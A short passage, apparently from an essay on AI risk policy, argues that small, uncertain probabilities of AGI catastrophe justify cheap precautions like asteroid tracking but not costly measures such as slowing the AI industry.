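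The objection doesn't apply to the chance of AGI by 2050, which is not tiny on the panel's figures, but it does apply to claims about what a particular project will achieve. A researcher might have a one in a million chance of making the difference, and that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Governments face a similar problem when they pay to track asteroids, since the chance that one will end civilisation this century is well below one in 10,000. They can justify the expense because tracking is cheap and clearly helps. Slowing down the whole AI industry would cost far more, so it needs better evidence than an illustrative one in 20.
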